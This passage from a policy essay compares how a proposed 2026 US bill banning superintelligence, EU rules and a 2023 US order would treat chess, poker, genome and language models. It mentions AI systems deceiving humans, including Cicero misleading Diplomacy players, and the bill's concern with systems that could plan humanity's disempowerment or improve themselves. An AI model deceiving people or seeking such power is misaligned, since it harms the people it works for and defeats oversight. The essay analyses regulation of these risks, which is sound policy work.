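The most ambitious US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

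*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". A chess engine meets neither definition. The first requires breadth, while the second does not mention generality but requires both capability and planning, much like Carlsmith's account.

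The second definition alone would not cover the modified paperclip case, in which the person does the planning. But the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six such traits, and it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

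The weapons trait depends on a system's domain, so it could cover a biological design tool that has no goals and can do nothing else. That would close the gap in the European rules. But it is hard to decide how much help counts as uplift. A good structure predictor helps a little with almost any work on proteins, and a ban that covered it would stop a great deal of medical research. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want that.

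The deception trait could produce stranger results. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover Pluribus, which bluffs at poker, and Cicero, which misled people in Diplomacy. The bill describes precursor traits as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might exclude a poker program, but a court would have to decide how much those words narrow the ban. The ambiguity matters more here than it did for the 2023 order because the penalty is more serious than paperwork.

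Reason's main complaint is that the bill would seem to outlaw general models already in use, since its sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. That is a fair reading, though supporters of a ban may regard this as the bill's purpose. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would address only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law would test for ability in a single power-granting domain, and whether it covered narrow systems would depend on its wording. AlphaTensor, for instance, found faster ways to do the calculation that neural networks rely on most, but it could hardly have built its own successor.

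The table applies the three sets of rules to five systems, some of them hypothetical.

| System | EU rules for general-purpose models | US order of 2023 | US bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Exempt | No report | Probably allowed |
| Pluribus | Exempt | No report | Unclear, because it bluffs |
| Genome model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Probably exempt | Report required | Banned if it gives weapons uplift |
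| More dangerous genome model trained with 5 × 10²² operations | Probably exempt | No report | Banned if it gives weapons uplift |
| Leading language model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Report required | Probably banned |

The fourth row is the hardest for a lawmaker. Breadth and computing power are fairly easy to measure, but neither would identify the smaller genome model as the more dangerous one. The RAND index is meant to assess capability for misuse directly, which matches the danger better. But it requires scarce experts, involves judgements a company could challenge in court, and has to be repeated as tools improve. A regulator could use a low computing threshold to decide which biological models deserve this assessment, but would still need another way to find small ones.
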